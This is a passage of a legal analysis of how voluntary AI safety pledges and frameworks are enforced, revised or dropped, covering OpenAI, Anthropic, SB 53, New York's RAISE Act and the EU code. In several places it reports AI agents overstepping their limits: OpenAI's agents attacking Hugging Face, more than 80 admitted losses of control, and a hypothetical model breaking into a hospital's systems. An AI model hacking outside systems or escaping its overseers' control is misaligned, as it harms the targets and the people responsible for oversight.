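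The board committees promised in the 2026 accord could protect directors from liability, because a board with a working committee has at least tried to set up a monitoring system. But they could also expose directors to liability. If a committee's minutes record that a model went untested, the directors can hardly claim that they didn't know.

### The example case

The example developer is probably an ordinary business, in which case no attorney general can use charity law against it. If it instead had OpenAI's structure and had accepted the same terms, skipping the outside test would not by itself breach them. But if an email showed that directors had approved the release to meet a revenue target, which the terms forbid them to consider, California could sue over that decision. The White House pledge would then be evidence of what the company thought safety required.

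Under company law, a shareholder might obtain minutes showing that the head of safety told the board about the missing test and that the board went ahead anyway. The minutes would be good evidence of a conscious decision, especially if the safety framework also promised the test. But unless an accident follows, the company has lost little or nothing, so the directors have little to repay. If the model later breaks into a hospital's computers and the company pays $300 million to settle the resulting claims, the shareholder can try to recover that sum from the directors. The hospital could not bring this claim itself, and any money recovered would go back to the developer.

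## What remains when a commitment is revised, deleted or forgotten

So far the developer in the example case has left its pledges on its website while breaking one of them. A company can also let a commitment lapse, which means the commitment ends in practice without an announced withdrawal. The law treats a lapse very differently from an announced withdrawal.

### Five variations on the example

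The table shows how the main claims would fare if the developer behaved differently. SB 53 is California's frontier AI statute.

| What the developer does | Consumer law | Investor fraud claims | Contract and reliance | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses a deadline | Fades once the date has passed | Only if it told investors it had met the deadline | Only if a contract includes the deadline | Applies if the law requires the missing document |
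| Leaves the pledge online but ignores it | Strong | Possible, if executives knew | Possible for a customer who relied on it | Strong, if the pledge is in its framework |
| Openly changes it for future models | Only for customers tied to the old terms | None over later releases | Existing contracts survive | It must publish its reasons |
| Deletes it without notice | Possible for earlier customers | Weak, because silence alone isn't fraud | Existing contracts survive | Breach, if this materially changes the framework |
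| Ignores it after the government has lost interest | Unchanged, but with fewer enforcers | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |

A missed deadline is easy to prove, as the missing Seoul frameworks showed, but the promise soon stops misleading people. Anyone who reads today that a developer will publish a framework by February 2025 can see that the date has passed. Claims on behalf of earlier customers also expire. California's Unfair Competition Law allows four years, so a claim over the Seoul deadline would generally have to be filed by February 2029. Investors alleging fraud must sue within two years of when they should have discovered the facts, and no later than five years after the violation.

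If the pledge stays online, it gives every new visitor the same false impression. This is the original example, and it is still the best case for a claimant.

Deletion is harder to judge. Suppose the developer removes its testing pledge on 1 March and releases an untested model on 1 April. A business that subscribes on 2 April never saw the pledge, so it can't claim it was deceived. One that subscribed in February and renews every month may still believe the pledge, and the FTC could argue that the developer should have corrected that belief. The FTC made a similar charge against Gateway Learning, but Gateway had promised to notify its customers of changes. The Seoul signatories made a comparable promise when they agreed to explain changes publicly.

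Investors would have more difficulty, because *Macquarie* protects pure silence. Deleting the page could still hurt the developer in court, because the deletion suggests that somebody knew the pledge was no longer true, and web archives often keep the old page.

If the government loses interest in a commitment, the developer's legal position hardly changes, because customers still understand the website the same way. The exception is the False Claims Act, where a case is weaker if the agency kept paying after it knew of the breach. Enforcement becomes much harder, though, because proving that a developer didn't run a test usually takes a subpoena. A federal agency that has lost interest won't send one, but state attorneys general and foreign regulators still can.

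### Why an honest withdrawal usually works

Suppose the developer announces on 1 March that only its own staff will test future models. It replaces the list on its website, emails its customers and tells its investors. A month later it releases a model that no outsider has tested.

Almost every claim over a model's release fails if the developer publicly withdrew the relevant safety commitment first. Consumer and securities law punish false impressions, and the withdrawal corrects the impression the commitment gave. Promissory estoppel also fails, because nobody can reasonably rely on a promise after learning that the company has withdrawn it. The developer probably never had a contract with the government to breach.

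But the announcement has to reach the people who heard the promise, and it can't excuse the developer for releasing an untested model in February. If an email shows that the developer never meant to keep the promise, the promise was deceptive from the start, regardless of how the developer withdrew it.

A few obligations survive when a developer changes or drops a commitment. A hospital with a testing clause in a two-year contract can insist on testing until the contract ends. OpenAI can't end its 2025 agreement with California's attorney general without his written consent. Directors must still monitor the company's central risks, because that duty doesn't depend on the pledge.

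Companies would probably promise much less if they could never revise their commitments, and some commitments become pointless as the technology changes. But a company is most likely to want to withdraw a safety commitment when keeping it has become expensive, which is also when the public most needs it kept.

### Whether the 2023 pledges are still in force

The White House pledges of 2023 are meant, under their duration clause, to last until regulations cover "substantially the same issues", and a change of president does not meet that condition. President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but Wang and colleagues note that this did not undo the companies' commitments.

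A company might argue that the pledges had already ended by then. Biden's October 2023 order, which included rules on reporting safety tests, was arguably a regulation on the same issues, and rescinding it would not revive expired pledges. But Apple signed the same commitments in July 2024, and Apple and the White House would have had little reason to do so if they thought the pledges had expired nine months earlier.

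SB 53 is a better candidate because it deals with testing, security and public reporting, and has been in force since 1 January 2026. One objection is that it is a state law. In the text reproduced in Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks*, the administration writes of advancing "this agenda at home" and working with allies abroad, which suggests that the drafters had federal rules in mind.

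Another objection is that SB 53 covers only some of the pledges, with no rules on bug bounties, watermarks or research into bias. If the clause treats the eight pledges as a package, SB 53 probably doesn't cover enough to end them. If each pledge expires separately, the one on public reporting may have ended while the one on bug bounties continues. Outside testing is the hardest case, since SB 53 requires developers to disclose whether outsiders took part but doesn't require them to use any. A defendant would point out that the clause refers to the same "issues", not the same duties.

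That reading could mean that the pledges ended for OpenAI but not for a much smaller signatory such as Stability AI, because the main duties in SB 53 apply only to large developers. That would be odd, and it seems more likely that most of the pledges are still in force for everyone. The defence is strongest for a large developer that skipped outside testing in 2026, and it fails for a release in 2025, before the statute took effect.

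In a consumer case, it may not matter much whether a California statute cancelled some of a developer's commitments, because few people who read a page headed "Our commitments" would guess that it had. A developer that thinks its pledges have expired can add a sentence to the page saying so.

### OpenAI's exception for competitors

OpenAI published the first version of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* summarises it as limiting a model's deployment or development according to its risk level. OpenAI could deploy a model only if the model's risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, whatever competitors did.

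The company changed this in April 2025. In OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it announced that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The full text, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), allows this only if OpenAI has rigorously confirmed what the rival did and:

- judges that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
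- publicly acknowledges the adjustment;
- keeps its safeguards "more protective" than the rival's and shares information to prove it.

OpenAI argued that a rival's release could raise the risk for everyone and make OpenAI's own safeguards less effective. The argument has some merit, because if anyone can get help with a weapon from one chatbot, another's refusal does less good. But Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism, and the conditions don't fully prevent a decline in safeguards. OpenAI could lower its safeguards to just above a careless rival's, and a third company with a similar clause could then do the same.

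The clause makes OpenAI harder to sue. A customer who subscribed in May 2025 can't complain that OpenAI later used a right it had openly reserved. However, OpenAI's promise to acknowledge any adjustment is firm, and easier to check than most safety pledges. If OpenAI lowered its safeguards for this reason without disclosing it, the clause would help the claimant.

An open revision can also include changes that few people notice. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained that the company's list of changes left out a reduction in its testing of fine-tuned models, which have had extra training for a particular purpose. OpenAI could answer that it published the whole document and anyone could compare the two versions. A court might accept that answer more readily if the person suing were an investor with analysts than if they were an ordinary subscriber.

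The 2025 framework also commits OpenAI to halt further development if a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI determined on 7 August 2026 that its Astra models might have reached that level. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI described a two-week pause in some training and said that its largest planned run remained on hold. It attributed the slowdown both to Astra and to its agents' attack on Hugging Face. It released GPT-6 Astra in September.

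Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on whether the controls it introduced that summer amount to a Critical standard. OpenAI writes that standard itself, so an outsider would struggle to prove a breach. But the company held back valuable work, and it says the new security requirements came at "great cost".

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic went further than OpenAI and gave up a central commitment. The old version of its Responsible Scaling Policy set capability levels and the safeguards each required. According to PC Gamer, Anthropic originally wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, also describe the old policy as containing a commitment to pause.

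Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other developers do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company's concrete plans are now in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose targets Anthropic calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared".

Anthropic gave three reasons. Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. It had found little appetite in government for safety regulation. And one company alone might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards it would need for more capable models. As an example, Anthropic cited a RAND report that called the highest standard of model security "currently not possible". Semafor reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead".

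The word "nonbinding" will make it very hard for a new customer or investor to claim that they relied on a roadmap target. But Anthropic also promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, to grade its progress publicly and, in certain circumstances, to have outside experts review its risk reports. These promises are more modest than the important one they replaced, but it would be obvious if Anthropic broke them, whereas a breach of the old promise would have been hard to prove.

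The rewrite also makes it less clear what Anthropic's Seoul commitments require. Anthropic has not withdrawn its promise there to stop work on a model that proves too dangerous. The Seoul text lets companies revise their approach if they explain why, which Anthropic did at length. But the promise to stop means little unless the company has set a threshold that triggers it. A claimant would have to look for one in the new policy, which Anthropic keeps revising; it had already reached version 3.4 by 8 July.

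Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, criticises Anthropic for giving up hard commitments but argues that breaking them officially is "higher integrity than silently breaking them later". The law also treats open revision more favourably than silent breach. It may be too lenient, because Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause before it had to decide whether to honour it, and nobody acquired a legal claim as a result.

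### What SB 53 makes binding

A statute can make a company keep its published promises while they are in force. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. This covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year (Mayer Brown, 2025).

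The framework must describe how the company sets risk thresholds, reduces catastrophic risks, protects unreleased model weights and responds to safety incidents, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). If the company materially changes the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. For each new model, it must also publish a report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of any outside evaluators, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

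The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements. According to ZwillGen, no frontier developer may make such statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, and a large developer may not make them about whether it complies with its framework. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt.

Under these rules, unlike in a consumer case, the state doesn't need to find a customer who cared about the promise or argue over whether a broken promise counts as a false statement. If the example developer's framework says that outsiders will test every major model, skipping the test is itself a violation. If the framework makes no such promise, the developer may skip the test, but its report must disclose that no outsiders were involved, which is currently very hard for the public to find out.

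Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation. That is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to be covered. The law also addresses only catastrophic risk, broadly the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The California State Assembly analysis lists exclusions, including information already public elsewhere in much the same form.

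A more basic limit is that companies write their own frameworks and can weaken them. They may be able to release a model before announcing the change that permits it, because they have up to 30 days after the change to publish their justification. The attorney general could argue that a company must follow its published framework until it publishes a new one. This seems the better reading, because otherwise the duty to publish would achieve little in the weeks before the change is announced, when it matters most.

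Companies can also keep two documents. OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to show how its practices align with SB 53 and European law (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework and still calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. If only the compliance document counts under the statute, a company can put its cautious promises in that document and its ambitious ones in the other. OpenAI may have made this harder for itself by writing in its framework that the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices". The ban on misleading statements applies to both documents, whatever the company calls them.

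### The alleged violations by OpenAI

The Midas Project, the watchdog group that graded the Seoul frameworks, has accused OpenAI several times of breaking SB 53. The first accusation, which Nolan (2026) reported in February, was that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI disputes this, saying its own wording is ambiguous.

The wording favours the Midas Project. The 2025 framework's table of safeguards requires these protections for large-scale internal use of any model with high cyber capabilities, with no further condition. Long-range autonomy, the condition OpenAI now relies on, appears only in the adjacent column, which describes the risk. OpenAI can argue that the two columns should be read together, but it could have put the condition in the requirement.

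The later accusations rest on the new compliance document, in which OpenAI says it will assess each new model for four kinds of risk (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and give each risk a tier from one to three. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI had assessed the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models under its older Preparedness Framework, which, according to the Midas Project, has no assessment for loss of control.

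OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It also said that the compliance document explains how its practices fit the legal requirements. OpenAI might have assigned the tiers internally without publishing them, which would answer the charge that it ignored its own framework but would not fulfill the separate duty to publish a summary of its risk assessments. If the state proved one violation for each of the three releases, the maximum penalty would be $3 million.

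California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has not publicly adopted these accusations. His office said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California law while it investigated the attack on Hugging Face. When the state sued OpenAI in November, the caption of its complaint cited the Unfair Competition Law and nuisance law but not SB 53, although a breach of SB 53 could support the unfair competition claim.

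The suit also exposes a gap in the reporting rules. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that OpenAI is accused of withholding details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company". SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. But a loss of control generally counts only if someone is hurt, major damage follows or the model deliberately evades its safeguards. OpenAI may therefore not have had to report many of the more than 80 times it admits losing control of its agents.

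### New York and the European code

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and lawmakers then amended it to follow California's SB 53 more closely. From 1 January 2027, large developers will have to publish and follow a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours. New York's attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The Act's main benefit is to add a second enforcer, which would matter if California's attorney general lost interest in enforcing SB 53.

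Companies can choose whether to sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. But the EU's AI Act imposes duties on every provider of the most capable models, and the code is one way to show compliance. A provider that refuses to sign must satisfy the European Commission by other means. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It is not known to have fined any provider under these powers.

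The code comes closest to requiring what the developer in the example pledged but failed to do. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched properly and found no suitable evaluator. The developer in the example could not skip this testing merely by deciding that its testers were too busy. Mistral, which missed the Seoul deadline, must also give the Commission a safety framework if any of its models is powerful enough to be covered.

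| Promise | SB 53 | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing of major models (2023) | Disclosure only, unless the framework promises it | Required, with exceptions |
| Security of unreleased weights (2023) | The company must describe its practices and follow them | Required |
| Public reports on major models (2023) | Required | Report goes to the Commission; a public summary only where necessary |
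| Publishing a framework and explaining changes (2024) | Required of large developers | Both go to the Commission |
| Not deploying above a risk threshold (2024) | Only if the framework promises it | Required, under criteria the company sets |
| Sharing risk information with other companies (2023) | Not covered | Mostly not covered |
| Research on bias and privacy; help with society's challenges (2023) | Not covered | Not covered |

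SB 53 doesn't cover watermarks, but another California law does, as does EU law. The omission of the promises in the table's last row matters little, because they were too vague to enforce. The omission of information sharing is more serious. If a developer discovers a way around a common safeguard and doesn't warn its competitors, their customers could be exposed for months. That would go against the 2023 pledge to "work toward" such sharing, but California could not seek a penalty for it under SB 53.
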